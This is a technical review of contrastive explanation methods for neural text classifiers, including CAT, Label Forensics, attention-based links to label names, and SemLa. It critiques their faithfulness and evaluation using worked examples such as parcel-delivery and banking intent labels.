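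They applied this to a small decision tree that sorts irises into three species. For a flower classified as versicolor rather than virginica, the shared part was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm. The reason for versicolor was a petal width of at most 1.65 cm, and the reason for virginica was a greater width. The lower limit on length applies to both species and rules out the third, setosa. It plays the same role as "parcel" in the delivery example, but here the explanation includes it.

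The shortest explanation can leave out something useful. In another example, the rules classify a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. They classify it as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, but no grey wing.

The smallest change and the shortest reasons can give different answers to why a bird is a pelican rather than a seagull. Here, the smallest change that would make the bird a seagull is to remove its pouch and make it small. The shortest pair of reasons is that it is a pelican because it has a pouch, and that it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. This pair is shorter because it lists a grey wing, which is one property, instead of a white body and webbed feet, which are two. But it requires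 three changes instead of two, and it leaves out that the bird already has those two features of a seagull.

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) compares two individuals instead of two labels. Suppose a company interviewed Alice but not Bob. Its rules require a journal publication and either funding or leadership of a research group. Alice has all three. Bob has published only at a conference, has no funding and doesn't lead a group.

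Separate explanations of why Alice got an interview and why Bob didn't may cite her group and his lack of funding. Koopmann and colleagues require both halves of a contrastive explanation to follow the same pattern. For example, both people have published, but only Alice has published in a journal and only she has funding. The explanation also lists any known facts that conflict with Bob meeting the conditions. If only group leaders qualified, and the rules barred postdocs from leading a group, it would list the fact that Bob is a postdoc.

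Koopmann and colleagues also show that minimising the difference alone can produce a useless explanation. For example, the explanation that Alice was interviewed and Bob wasn't has a minimal difference, but it merely repeats the question. Requiring an explanation to include as much common ground as possible rules this one out. In the delivery example, this would be a reason to mention "parcel" after all, since the remaining words make more sense to a reader who knows the choice was between two parcel problems.

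*Rethinking Explanations* treats common ground differently. It separates the reasons for the fact, the reasons for the foil that are true, and the reasons for the foil that are missing, but leaves out any reasons the fact and foil share. If Alice and Bob are both qualified, the explanation doesn't mention it. This shows both sides of the difference, but it would still leave out "parcel".

Yet *Rethinking Explanations* also argues against always choosing the shortest explanation. A short one might say that Alice has a degree and a licence, which make her an expert, and that Bob isn't an expert. A longer one might list several achievements that Alice has and Bob lacks. The paper favours the longer kind because it describes Alice and Bob in the same terms, which makes them easier to compare. Battogtokh and colleagues want something similar for labels, since an aspect helps compare two labels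 only if one can check it against both.

Naming a foil can still greatly simplify an explanation. *Rethinking Explanations* proves that the number of separate justifications for a fact can grow exponentially with the size of the system, while there is only one shortest explanation of why the fact holds rather than a particular foil.

In tests, the two sides of a contrast often had little in common. Koopmann and colleagues generated questions from 81 collections of facts and rules, and their explanations contained fewer than 0.5 shared facts on average. In the tests for *Rethinking Explanations*, the facts needed for the two sides overlapped by only 13.5 per cent. But both papers generated the questions automatically, and many of the collections that Koopmann and colleagues used had a simple structure. Two labels that a classifier confuses would probably have more in common. *Rethinking Explanations*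 defines contrasts between two categories for one individual, which is the closest equivalent to a classifier's mistake, but its experiments cover only contrasts between individuals.

These methods are also hard to apply to neural text classifiers. Geibinger and colleagues prove that finding the smallest explanation is, in general, at least as hard as any problem in a class believed to be harder than NP, and their case studies used decision trees with at most four levels. More importantly, the rules already contain named properties, such as "beak pouch" or "petal width". A neural classifier has only vectors and weights, so a method that explains its errors in terms of aspects must first find and name those aspects.

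## Naming the topics behind an edit and behind a label

One way to get named properties is to take them from other datasets, as *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2022) does with CAT (Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text). Like MiCE, CAT makes a small edit that changes the classifier's label, but it also lists the topics that the edit added or removed. It detects topics such as politics, travel or medicine using separate models called attribute classifiers.

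Of the 42 topics, 22 come from HuffPost headlines and 20 from newsgroup posts. Each HuffPost topic has its own classifier, so a text can score highly on several. A single classifier covers the newsgroup topics and divides a total score of 1 among all 20.

Chemmengath and colleagues added topics because some small edits that change a label are more informative than others. Their news classifier labelled the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed the label to business, and so did replacing "time" with "investment". They consider the first edit more informative because the headline is still about technologies after the second.

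### How CAT chooses an edit

CAT looks for the edited text $x'$ with the highest value of

$$\max_i |\zeta_i(x') - \zeta_i(x)| \;-\; \beta N \;+\; \lambda \max_{j \neq P}\big[f_j(x') - f_P(x)\big] \;+\; \eta\, p(x') \;-\; \nu\, d(x, x')$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the score for topic $i$, $f_j$ is the explained classifier's score for label $j$, and $N$ is the number of topics whose scores change by more than a threshold $\tau$.

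The first term rewards an edit that changes at least one topic a lot. CAT reports every topic that changes by more than the threshold, with a plus or a minus, and the second term subtracts a penalty for each one to keep the list short. The third term rewards a high score for some label other than the original one. The fourth rewards fluency, which CAT estimates by using BERT to score how well the new words fit, and the last penalises each changed word.

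Chemmengath and colleagues set the weights by looking at explanations for 50 training texts. They chose $\lambda = 5$, $\beta = 3$, $\nu = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, with a threshold of 0.3 for the HuffPost topics and 0.05 for the newsgroup topics. If the topic scores are probabilities, as these thresholds suggest, the weights work against the stated aim. An edit can gain at most 1 from the first term but loses 3 for every topic it changes enough for CAT to report, so the first two terms together favour edits with no reportable topics. The topics on CAT's lists are then probably side effects of edits that scored well on the other terms.

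The third term accepts any label except the original, so CAT chooses the foil itself. This matters for debugging because, when CAT explains an error, the edit may lead to a label other than the gold label. Replacing the maximum with the gold label's score would fix this.

To find candidates, CAT ranks the words of the text with Integrated Gradients, masks the important ones and uses BERT to fill the blanks. It also tries inserting words next to them. If one change isn't enough, it keeps the best candidates and changes another word in each. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, note that editors of this kind are convenient because the language model needs no extra training, but that the words it suggests often need filtering. CAT uses the formula to filter them.

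### A headline about file sharing

One headline reported that the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, was cheering a "File-Swapping Decision". The classifier labelled it science and technology. CAT replaced "File" with "Salary", and the label changed to sports. According to the attribute classifiers, the edit added the topics baseball, hockey and "for sale", and removed arts, Windows and cryptography.

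The topics make the edit easier to understand. A reader might not connect "salary" with sports, but "baseball" and "hockey" suggest players' pay. Chemmengath and colleagues also conclude that the classifier now treats Kazaa as a sports team. This seems unlikely, because the classifier combines the vectors of a headline's word pieces without regard to their order, so it cannot determine who owns what. "Salary" and "owner" may just be common in sports headlines. A developer could test this by adding "salary" to headlines about other subjects.

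Some of the listed topics may also appear because the newsgroup classifier's topic scores have a fixed total. If cryptography falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the other 19 topics must gain 0.30 between them, even if the new text has nothing to do with any of them. CAT reports "hockey" as added if its score rises by just over 0.05.

### Smaller edits than MiCE

Chemmengath and colleagues compared CAT with MiCE on 500 texts from each of four datasets, using RoBERTa classifiers. The table shows how many labels each method changed and the average edit size.

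| Dataset | Number of labels | MiCE | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (AG News) | 4 | 100%, 42% | 100%, 19% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 99%, 35% | 100%, 11% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 81%, 28% | 100%, 9% |
| Sentence pairs | 3 | 100%, 25% | 100%, 7% |

CAT's edits were much smaller, and except on the headlines, their fluency was closer to that of the original texts. CAT took about twice as long as MiCE per explanation, not counting the time to train MiCE's editor. On a simpler classifier, CAT also did better than GYC, an older method that alters the internal state of the language model GPT-2. GYC changed between 42 and 72 per cent of the labels on the three datasets where it worked, while CAT changed all of them.

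But CAT had an easier task on three of the datasets, since MiCE has to reach a particular foil and CAT can move to the nearest label. This advantage probably mattered most on DBpedia, which has 14 labels. It can't explain the result on Yelp, where there is only one other label and CAT still changed about a third as many words as MiCE. The comparison doesn't include a version of CAT without topics, so it doesn't show whether the topics contributed to the smaller edits.

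### Can people guess the label?

Two user studies did include such a version. In the first, 37 people with backgrounds such as data science and engineering compared CAT with GYC. In the second, 38 people compared CAT with MiCE. Participants saw a news headline, an edited version and the classifier's label for the edited version, then guessed the label of the original. With CAT, they also saw the topics.

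People guessed better with CAT than with GYC or MiCE, though MiCE came much closer than GYC did. In the first study, people gave more correct answers with the topics than without them. They also gave fewer wrong answers, partly because more of them chose "can't tell". They rated CAT highest for how complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable its explanations were.

However, a topic can reveal the label without explaining why the classifier chose it. The four labels were business, science and technology, world, and sports, and the 42 topics include money, science, world and sports. Someone who reads that an edit removed "money" can guess that the original label was business. The participants also never had to explain a mistake or find its cause, so the studies don't show that topics help with debugging.

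### Topics of the text or reasons of the model

CAT computes its list of topics by subtracting $\zeta_i(x)$ from $\zeta_i(x')$. The classifier being explained affects which edit CAT picks, but once CAT has picked one, the topics depend only on the two texts. If a second classifier changed its label after the same edit for an entirely different reason, CAT would report the same topics for both classifiers.

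Cryptography is among the added or removed topics in 8 of the 13 news examples printed in the paper, though none of the headlines is about it. In 7 of those 8, CAT reports cryptography as added when the label changes to science and technology, or as removed when the label changes from science and technology. "Cryptography" seems to be the attribute classifiers' nearest match for technology in general, so reporting it mostly repeats that the label changed, which the developer already knew.

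Topics can also mislead people about what the classifier learned. Replacing "Factory" with "population" in a headline about growth added the topic politics, removed the topics money and travel, and changed the label from business to science and technology. In another headline, edits that included replacing "corruption" with "funds" removed politics, added money and changed the label from world to business. Chemmengath and colleagues conclude that the classifier associates business with politics. But politics was added when the label changed from business and removed when the label changed to business, so the examples, if anything, suggest the opposite.

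A list of topics can miss the important one too. The 2021 version of *Let the CAT out of the bag* includes a classifier for hate speech. Replacing "girl" with "patient" in one tweet changed its label from hate to not hate, and inserting "women" into another changed its label from not hate to hate. Chemmengath and colleagues rightly see a possible bias in these edits. None of the four main examples that add or remove a word for women lists the topic "women", although it is one of the 42 topics and two further examples in the appendix do list it. The topics listed for the tweet about the girl were medicine, parenting and arts, so the changed words are a better clue to the possible bias here than the topics are.

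To find out whether a topic influences the classifier, one has to change the topic and see how the output changes. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test explanation methods. A language model writes a text from a list of facts, such as a job applicant's education and experience, then writes it again after one fact and anything that depends on it have changed. The difference in the classifier's output is the true effect, which an explanation method has to estimate. The best method, which found similar texts that differed in the relevant fact, put the effects of two changes in the right order about 74 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent for guessing.

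Other work tests concepts inside the model. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) alters a concept in the model's hidden vectors and measures how much the output changes, much as Jacovi and colleagues did with gender. *NeuroFaith* (2025) checks the concepts that a language model mentions when explaining its answer. For one news article, the model mentioned "sport event" and "athletic competition", and both were important to the prediction. Chemmengath and colleagues report no comparable test of CAT's topics. A developer could run a rough one by adding several different political words to business headlines and recording how far the business logit falls.

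Even topics that passed such a test would not always show how a word relates to each label, which is what Battogtokh and colleagues ask. None of the 42 topics separates "late delivery" from "lost parcel", for example. Chemmengath and colleagues accept that "good explanations require good attributes", and note that their news topics often don't help with restaurant reviews. When CAT replaced "rude" with "perfect" in a review, its output listed an increase in cryptography and decreases in entertainment, medicine and space. They suggest that topic models, which group words without labelled data, could supply better attributes. For a company's own labels, the words in the labels' names would be a more direct source.

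### Working out what a label means to the classifier

CAT describes a difference between two texts. A developer may also want to know what each label means to the classifier, which can differ from what its name suggests. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, try to recover this meaning from a classifier that returns only a label, without probabilities or documentation. They collect sentences that receive each label and summarise them:

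1. They go through WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and have a language model write a sentence for each word. The classifier labels every sentence. Labels with too few examples get more from related words, paraphrases and a collection of harmful texts.
2. They test how stable each sentence's label is. A version of T5 turns the sentence into vectors, and random noise added to these vectors makes it write a variation. The more noise a sentence tolerates while, say, 70 per cent of its variations keep the label, the more stable it is.
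3. They keep the sentences with the best combination of stability, similarity to others with the same label, and distance from those with different labels.
4. A language model reads these sentences and suggests short descriptions of the label.

To measure how well a description $d$ fits, a separate model judges whether each of the selected sentences $S$ entails it. The hit rate is the share of sentences whose entailment score $e(s, d)$ reaches a threshold, such as 0.6:

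$$H(d) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[e(s, d) \geq 0.6\big]$$

The measure checks only whether the description fits the label's own sentences, so a description as vague as "something happened" could score well for every label.

Du and colleagues tested the method on five classifiers. They don't report the hit rates, but they do report how often new variations of the sentences received the intended label, which was 92 per cent on average and ranged from 87 per cent for a classifier with five sentiment ratings to 96 per cent for a spam detector. The method therefore reliably finds texts that receive a label, but the quality of its descriptions varies. For an emotion classifier, it described joy as "joy, cheerfulness" and fear as "fear, danger". For the spam detector, it described spam as "irrationality, trustlessness" and ordinary messages as "brightness, cleanliness", and few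 people would guess from these that the classifier detects spam.

One likely reason is that the sentences are written from dictionary words, and most of them don't resemble email. A spam detector has to label anything it receives, even a sentence about a poet, so the descriptions may show how the classifier treats unfamiliar text rather than the messages it normally sees. Starting from real messages would probably help a developer more.

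Du and colleagues also applied the method to an undocumented classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical and those with label 1 mostly favourable, so they concluded that the classifier detects sentiment. They also compared the sentences with those for the other five classifiers. Label 0 was closest to "very negative", with a similarity of 0.36, but ordinary email came next at 0.31, so the sentences themselves are better evidence than the match.

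*UNBOX* (2026) describes the classes of image classifiers in a similar way. It repeatedly rewrites a description, generates an image from it and checks how strongly the classifier responds. Unlike Du and colleagues' method, it needs the classifier's probabilities.

### Comparing the descriptions of two labels

Descriptions of two labels can suggest how the classifier separates them. For the sentiment classifier, the method described "negative" as "fatigue, weakened" and "very negative" as "theft, fraud". This suggests the classifier might give a review the lowest rating because it mentions a crime, even if the reviewer was only mildly annoyed. A developer could test this by adding a mention of theft to several lukewarm reviews.

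Du and colleagues also measured the ratio of the distance between different labels' sentences to the spread of sentences within each label. Using one similarity model, they found a ratio of 1.92 for the spam detector but only 1.07 for the sentiment ratings, whose meanings overlap. The ratio is an average over all pairs of labels, so it doesn't show which two the classifier is likely to confuse, though computing it for each pair would. But the distances come from a separate language model, so, like CAT's topics, they describe the sentences and not how the classifier compares them.

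Computing the hit rate for both labels, which Du and colleagues don't try, could make it contrastive. In the delivery example, "about a parcel" would probably fit most sentences for both late delivery and lost parcel. If "mentions a weekday" fitted 60 per cent of the sentences for late delivery and 5 per cent of those for lost parcel, it might be what separates them. Reporting both rates would also show what the labels have in common.

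The method cannot explain an individual error because it does not use the misclassified text. Its description of "late delivery" would be the same for every message, whether the label was due to "Tuesday", "waiting" or "tracking". Even if the description mentioned weekdays, the developer would still have to mask "Tuesday" in the message to find out whether it had affected that message's label.

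## Linking words in the text to words in the label's name

The name of a label often states some of its aspects. In "lost parcel", "parcel" is the thing the message is about and "lost" is what happened to it. An ordinary classifier can't use these words because label names aren't part of its input. It has only a row of weights for each label, and it would work the same way if the labels had numbers instead of names.

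In 2023, Battogtokh and colleagues presented a framework in which the classifier takes the label's name as input together with the text. It addresses their complaint that minimal methods don't show how a word relates to each label. *Munkhtulga Battogtokh presents paper at ECAI 2023* (2024), a news item from the British doctoral training centre STAI CDT, quotes Battogtokh on the aim, which is that the explanation should state which aspects the model needs to look for and whether it finds them in the text, with a missing aspect mattering as much as one that is present.

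### One reading per label

Battogtokh and colleagues train BERT on pairs. Each input consists of a text $x$, a separator and the name $c_i$ of one label. The output is a match score $m(x, c_i)$, the model's probability that the two belong together. The classifier goes through the whole list and returns the label with the highest score:

$$\text{prediction} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; m(x, c_i)$$

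A match score compares "match" with "no match" for a single label, so a drop in it can be interpreted without the scores of other labels, unlike a drop in an ordinary logit.

The links come from attention, the mechanism by which models like BERT combine information from different words. Each attention head replaces a word's vector with a weighted mix of vectors computed from all the words in the input. The weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

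$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the two words. The weights that a word gives out are always positive and add up to 1. Because the text and the name share one input, some of these weights run from words of the text to words of the name or back, and Battogtokh and colleagues use them as links.

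Here are some invented links for the parcel message, which the classifier labelled "late delivery" instead of "lost parcel". The first two columns of numbers come from one reading and the last two from another.

| Word in the message | "late" | "delivery" | "lost" | "parcel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| tracking | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
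| parcel | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Ordinary importance scores would give "parcel" one number per label. The links suggest that the word matched "delivery" in one name and "parcel" in the other, which made both labels plausible. They also suggest that the classifier chose the wrong label because "waiting" and "Tuesday" both matched "late", while nothing in the message matched "lost", although a blank tracking page is a fair hint that a parcel has gone missing. A developer could add training messages in which people describe a loss without using the word "lost".

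The labels' names contain different words, so the two readings can't be subtracted link by link. Instead, the reader compares the two readings side by side.

### Three lists of customer requests

Battogtokh and colleagues tested the framework on three datasets for intent recognition, the task of working out what a user wants. BANKING77 contains questions from bank customers under 77 labels, some of them very similar, such as one for a card that hasn't arrived and one for how long delivery takes. HWU64 has 64 labels for requests to a home assistant, and CLINC150 has 150 labels across ten subjects, including travel and banking. These label sets are much closer to the hard case than the five medical occupations that Eberle and colleagues used.

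Training used 11 pairs for each text: the text with its correct label name, the text with five random wrong names, and the correct name with five random texts from other labels. Pairing every text with every label would have taken too long. Training took about an hour per dataset, compared with 20 minutes for an ordinary BERT classifier.

Wrong names drawn at random are mostly easy to reject. In BANKING77, a label's closest neighbour has a 5 in 76 chance, or about 7 per cent, of being among the five wrong names, so the classifier is trained relatively little on the distinctions a developer will later ask about. Drawing the wrong names from similar labels would probably train it more on those distinctions.

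The pair classifier was about as accurate as an existing benchmark that leaves BERT unchanged, and nearly as accurate as the ordinary BERT classifier. But a company that already has an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to benefit, because the pair classifier's word links don't explain the ordinary classifier's mistakes.

### Recovering the choice from the links

To test faithfulness, Battogtokh and colleagues checked whether simple rules could predict the classifier's choice from the links alone. For each misclassified text, they applied a rule to the links for the fact and for the gold label, and tested whether it picked the label the classifier had preferred. For each correctly classified text, they used the label with the most similar name as the foil.

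As their names suggest, the magnitude rule goes by how strong the links are and the concentration rule by how far they gather in a few places. The table shows average success rates for BERT in the lighter version of the test, which asked about one foil per text. (The main version asked about every possible foil.)

| Rule | Misclassified texts | All test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 62.8% | 82.5% |
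| Magnitude and concentration combined | 89.1% | 97.8% |

On the errors, the magnitude rule did only 13 points better than guessing at random between two labels, which would succeed half the time. The concentration rule did worse, but still better than chance.

The right baseline for the combined rule depends on how it combines the two rules. If each rule only names a label, always following the same one when they disagree gives that rule's own success rate, so this method can't account for the rise from 62.8 to 89.1 per cent. The combination could weigh how strongly each rule favours its label, in which case guessing would still succeed 50 per cent of the time. Or it could count as a success whenever at least one rule names the right label. Two independent coin tosses would then succeed 75 per cent of the time, which would make 89.1 per cent much less impressive.

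Either way, the rules worked less well on the errors, where a developer needs them most. This is unsurprising, since a classifier that makes a mistake has often given two labels similar scores. As Battogtokh and colleagues restricted the test to errors made with higher and higher confidence, the combined rule's success rate rose to 100 per cent, though the rise was uneven on BANKING77 and fewer texts remained at each step. This result is useful because the score of Jacovi and colleagues shrinks almost to nothing for confident errors.

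The concentration rule worked better with smaller values of its setting, $K$. Battogtokh and colleagues set $K$ to 1 after seeing this in the same evaluation, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. They repeated the test with DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The combined rule again did well, but this time concentration beat magnitude, so anyone using a single rule would have to check which one suits their model.

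I would expect the links to contain *some* trace of the choice, because they are part of the computation that produced it.

It is harder to establish whether the individual links mean what they seem to mean, and the test provides little evidence about that. If the magnitude rule adds up the links for each label, shuffling which words they connect would not change the result. But a developer reads the particular links, such as the one between "Tuesday" and "late".

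### What crowdworkers preferred

Battogtokh and colleagues also showed people two explanations side by side, one made of links and the other of ordinary importance scores from LIME or Integrated Gradients, and asked which they preferred. They report that the links explained the fine-grained relations between texts and labels better than either method.

To pass the first round of selection, participants needed at least an undergraduate education and had to correctly answer 11 of 12 questions about fine differences between English texts. In the second round, they rated six explanations of each kind, and the researchers removed people whose answers looked careless, such as those who made the same choice every time.

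The preference is evidence of plausibility, but it's partly a preference for a format. LIME and Integrated Gradients produce one number per word, so they couldn't show which part of a label's name a word went with. The participants also didn't have to find the cause of a mistake. Better tests would need suitable data, and Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, attribute the scarcity of research on explaining intent classifiers to a lack of such data.

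### The dispute over attention

The most serious objection to the framework comes from an earlier paper, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which tested whether attention shows which words a model relies on. The tests used BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with a single layer of attention on top.

They first used Kendall's tau to compare how words rank by attention weight with how they rank by the effect of leaving each one out. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For newsgroup posts, tau was between 0.05 and 0.14. For natural language inference, where the model reads a pair of sentences much as Battogtokh and colleagues' classifier reads a text and a name, it was about 0.44, so the attention weights were still far from a reliable guide to the important words.

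Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights with very different ones and found that the output often hardly changed. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but it gave the same prediction with new weights that favoured "was". They argue that if both sets of weights lead to the same output, it is misleading to present either as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only possible one. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On news articles, forcing the model to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

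They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, and gave both the original and alternative weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On medical records about anaemia, though, the original and alternative weights did equally well.

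Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report a reply that supports Battogtokh and colleagues more directly: attention matters much more when a model has to relate two sequences. Equal attention weights make translation substantially worse, while random weights make little difference to ordinary text classification. A classifier that matches texts with label names presumably needs its attention too. But the modest correlations for sentence pairs show that attention weights can be hard to interpret even when the model needs them.

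Bastings and Filippova advise developers to use gradients, LRP or masking instead of attention. Those methods follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, when each word's vector may already contain information from other words. This advice is sound for a developer who only wants to know which words mattered. But Battogtokh and colleagues want to know which words in the text go with which words in the label's name, and a list of scores for single words can't show that. Bastings and Filippova also mention an extension of Integrated Gradients that scores pairs of words, so attention isn't the only possible source of links.

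Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) isolates the part of the attention weights that affects the output and finds that replacing this part does change predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Explainable AI* (2026) objects that methods based only on attention omit other parts of the model, including the feed-forward layers. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention is useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model.

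### Markers that mean nothing to a reader

BERT's input also contains a marker at the start and a separator after each part. Battogtokh and colleagues left these out of their links because people can't interpret them. When they counted the opening marker and the first separator as part of the text, and the last separator as part of the label's name, the rules recovered more of the classifier's choices on all three datasets.

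Some of the information about the choice therefore passes through marker tokens, such as separators, that the explanation hides. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) finds heavy attention to these markers and attributes it to BERT's original training rather than to the task it learned afterwards. *Example-Driven Intent Prediction with Observers* (2020) argues that in intent classifiers, attention to the opening marker dilutes the words' own vectors. Including the markers in the explanation makes the links more faithful, but a developer would learn nothing from a strong link between "Tuesday" and a separator.

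### Checking a link by changing it

Attention weights have no sign. In the parcel example, "tracking" counted against "lost parcel", but a link between "tracking" and "lost" would look the same whether it raised or lowered the match score. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) applies Integrated Gradients to the attention weights instead of the words, which gives each link a score that can be positive or negative.

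There is also the question of which heads to use. BERT has 144, and averaging them treats all of them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and score a piece of text $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to $s$. They choose the coefficients so that the scores predict what happens when random parts of the input are missing. Their method worked about as well as removing parts of every new text, at a fraction of the cost, even where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. They tested it on language models that generate text, but one could fit the coefficients to match scores in the same way.

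For a single error, a developer can test a link directly by masking. Let $z(x, c)$ be the logit behind the match score, $x_{-i}$ the text without word $i$, and $c_{-j}$ the name without word $j$. The interaction between the two words is

$$I_{ij} = \big[z(x, c) - z(x_{-i}, c)\big] - \big[z(x, c_{-j}) - z(x_{-i}, c_{-j})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the text's word when the name is complete, and the second is its effect when the name lacks word $j$. Suppose the logit for "late delivery" is 6 and falls to 4 when "Tuesday" is removed from the text. If "late" is removed from the name, the logit is 3 with or without "Tuesday". The interaction is then 2, and "Tuesday" raises the logit only when the name contains "late", as the link suggested. If the logit without both words were 1, "Tuesday" would raise the logit by 2 with or without "late". The interaction would then be 0, and the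 link would be misleading, however strong it looked.

Testing every pair for this 15-word message and a two-word name takes 48 runs per label, and the classifier must be able to handle blanked-out words. This is practical for explaining one mistake. Routine use of the framework is a bigger problem, because each new message needs one run per label, or 150 runs with the labels of CLINC150. Finding the links for an explanation adds little computation to this, since the classifier has already processed the text with both names.

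### When the name is a poor guide

Even an accurate link only connects a word in the text to a word in the label's name, and the classifier may not have learned what the name ordinarily means. With enough training messages, it could treat "lost parcel" as an arbitrary code for whatever those messages have in common. A developer could check by renaming the label "missing package" and running the classifier again. If the match scores fall sharply, the classifier had learned the exact words more than their meaning. A stricter check would be to shuffle the names among the labels before training. If the classifier became just as accurate, its links would connect messages about lost parcels to words such as "refund", and accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

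Label names also leave out details. The name "Refund" doesn't specify whether the customer is asking for a refund, complaining that it hasn't arrived, or disputing the amount. Because the name is a single word, each word of the message has only one link to it, so the explanation again gives one number per word.

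## Explaining an error with example texts from both labels

A developer has little to compare a message with if all they have is the word "Refund", but messages with that label contain much more text to compare. "I returned the shoes three weeks ago and still don't have my money" shows that the label covers complaints about late refunds, and a new message could match any of its 13 words.

SemLa (Semantic Landscape) is a visual tool that explains a classifier's errors with example texts. Battogtokh, Davidescu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *SemLa* for classifiers with many similar labels, which they consider more likely to rely on misleading words. When a developer selects a text, the tool shows it beside its closest neighbour with the same label and a contrast text with a different label. If the classifier made a mistake, one example can represent the gold label and the other the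 label the classifier gave.

Unlike the classifier that reads label names, this approach works with a company's existing model, because an ordinary classifier already turns every text into a vector. The examples are also real texts, so they avoid the odd sentences that MiCE sometimes generates.

### Comparing one text with two others

SemLa presents the comparison as a short written summary, a graph of links between the words of the three texts, and a graph of how much each word contributes to the similarities between the texts.

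Suppose a bank customer writes "Can I get another card for my daughter?" The gold label is getting_spare_card, but the classifier outputs top_up_by_card_charge, which is for questions about the cost of adding money by card. The example text for the gold label is "How do I order a spare card?", and the one for the predicted label is "What is the fee for topping up by card?"

There are several ways to divide a similarity among words. In the simplest, the vector of each text is the average of its words' vectors. If the customer's text has $n$ words with vectors $t_i$ and the example has $m$ words with vectors $e_j$, their similarity is

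$$h \cdot h_e = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} t_i \cdot e_j$$

Each term in the sum is a link between two words. A word's share of the similarity is the sum of all its links. The table shows invented shares for the customer's text.

| Word | Similarity to top-up example | Similarity to spare-card example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| card | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| another | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
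| daughter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| all other words | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.70** | **0.65** | **0.05** |

A method that reported only the strongest distinguishing word would give "card". In the table, "card" also contributes more than any other word to the similarity with the correct label's example. The links could show that "another" matched "spare", which would mean the classifier had detected that the customer wanted an extra card, but "card" outweighed that match. This is close to what Battogtokh and colleagues ask of an explanation, since the examples show which aspect of a label a word relates to. The developer still has to recognise that aspect, because the graph has no name for it.

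### How "card" led to the wrong label

Battogtokh and colleagues used SemLa to investigate a BERT classifier trained on BANKING77, the dataset of bank customers' questions. It was 88.67 per cent accurate on the 3,080 test texts, so it got 349 wrong. (Newer models do better. In *RuleChef* (2026), a prompted language model correctly labelled over 98 per cent of 200 BANKING77 texts, though these covered only 25 of the labels.)

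They first listed the errors by label. The classifier had wrongly output top_up_by_card_charge in 3.2 per cent of them (about 11 texts), as often as any other label. A table of confusions showed that the most frequent one was mistaking getting_spare_card for this label, which had happened three times.

The next step was to look at both labels on SemLa's map, which places texts with similar vectors close together and shows words over the areas where they occur. "Card" appeared where the two labels overlapped, while "top" and "up" appeared only in the top-up label's area. About two thirds of the two labels' texts contained "card", as expected from the labels' names.

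Battogtokh and colleagues then examined the three errors. In each, the word "card" related the text to both labels. Since the classifier had chosen the wrong label, they suspected that it associated "card" more strongly with top-ups than with spare cards.

To check this, they compared groups of texts. "Card" occurred in more of the texts the classifier had labelled top_up_by_card_charge than in those it had labelled getting_spare_card. "Card" was also more frequent in the texts the classifier had labelled top_up_by_card_charge than in the texts that really belonged to that label, while "top" and "up" were less frequent. They concluded that the classifier gave "card" too much importance when predicting the top-up label.

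The word counts are weaker evidence than they may seem. Each of the three errors adds a text with "card" to the top-up group and removes one from the spare-card group, so the errors create part of the difference. Many other labels in BANKING77 also concern cards, so texts with those labels that the classifier mistook for top_up_by_card_charge would often contain "card", whatever caused the mistake.

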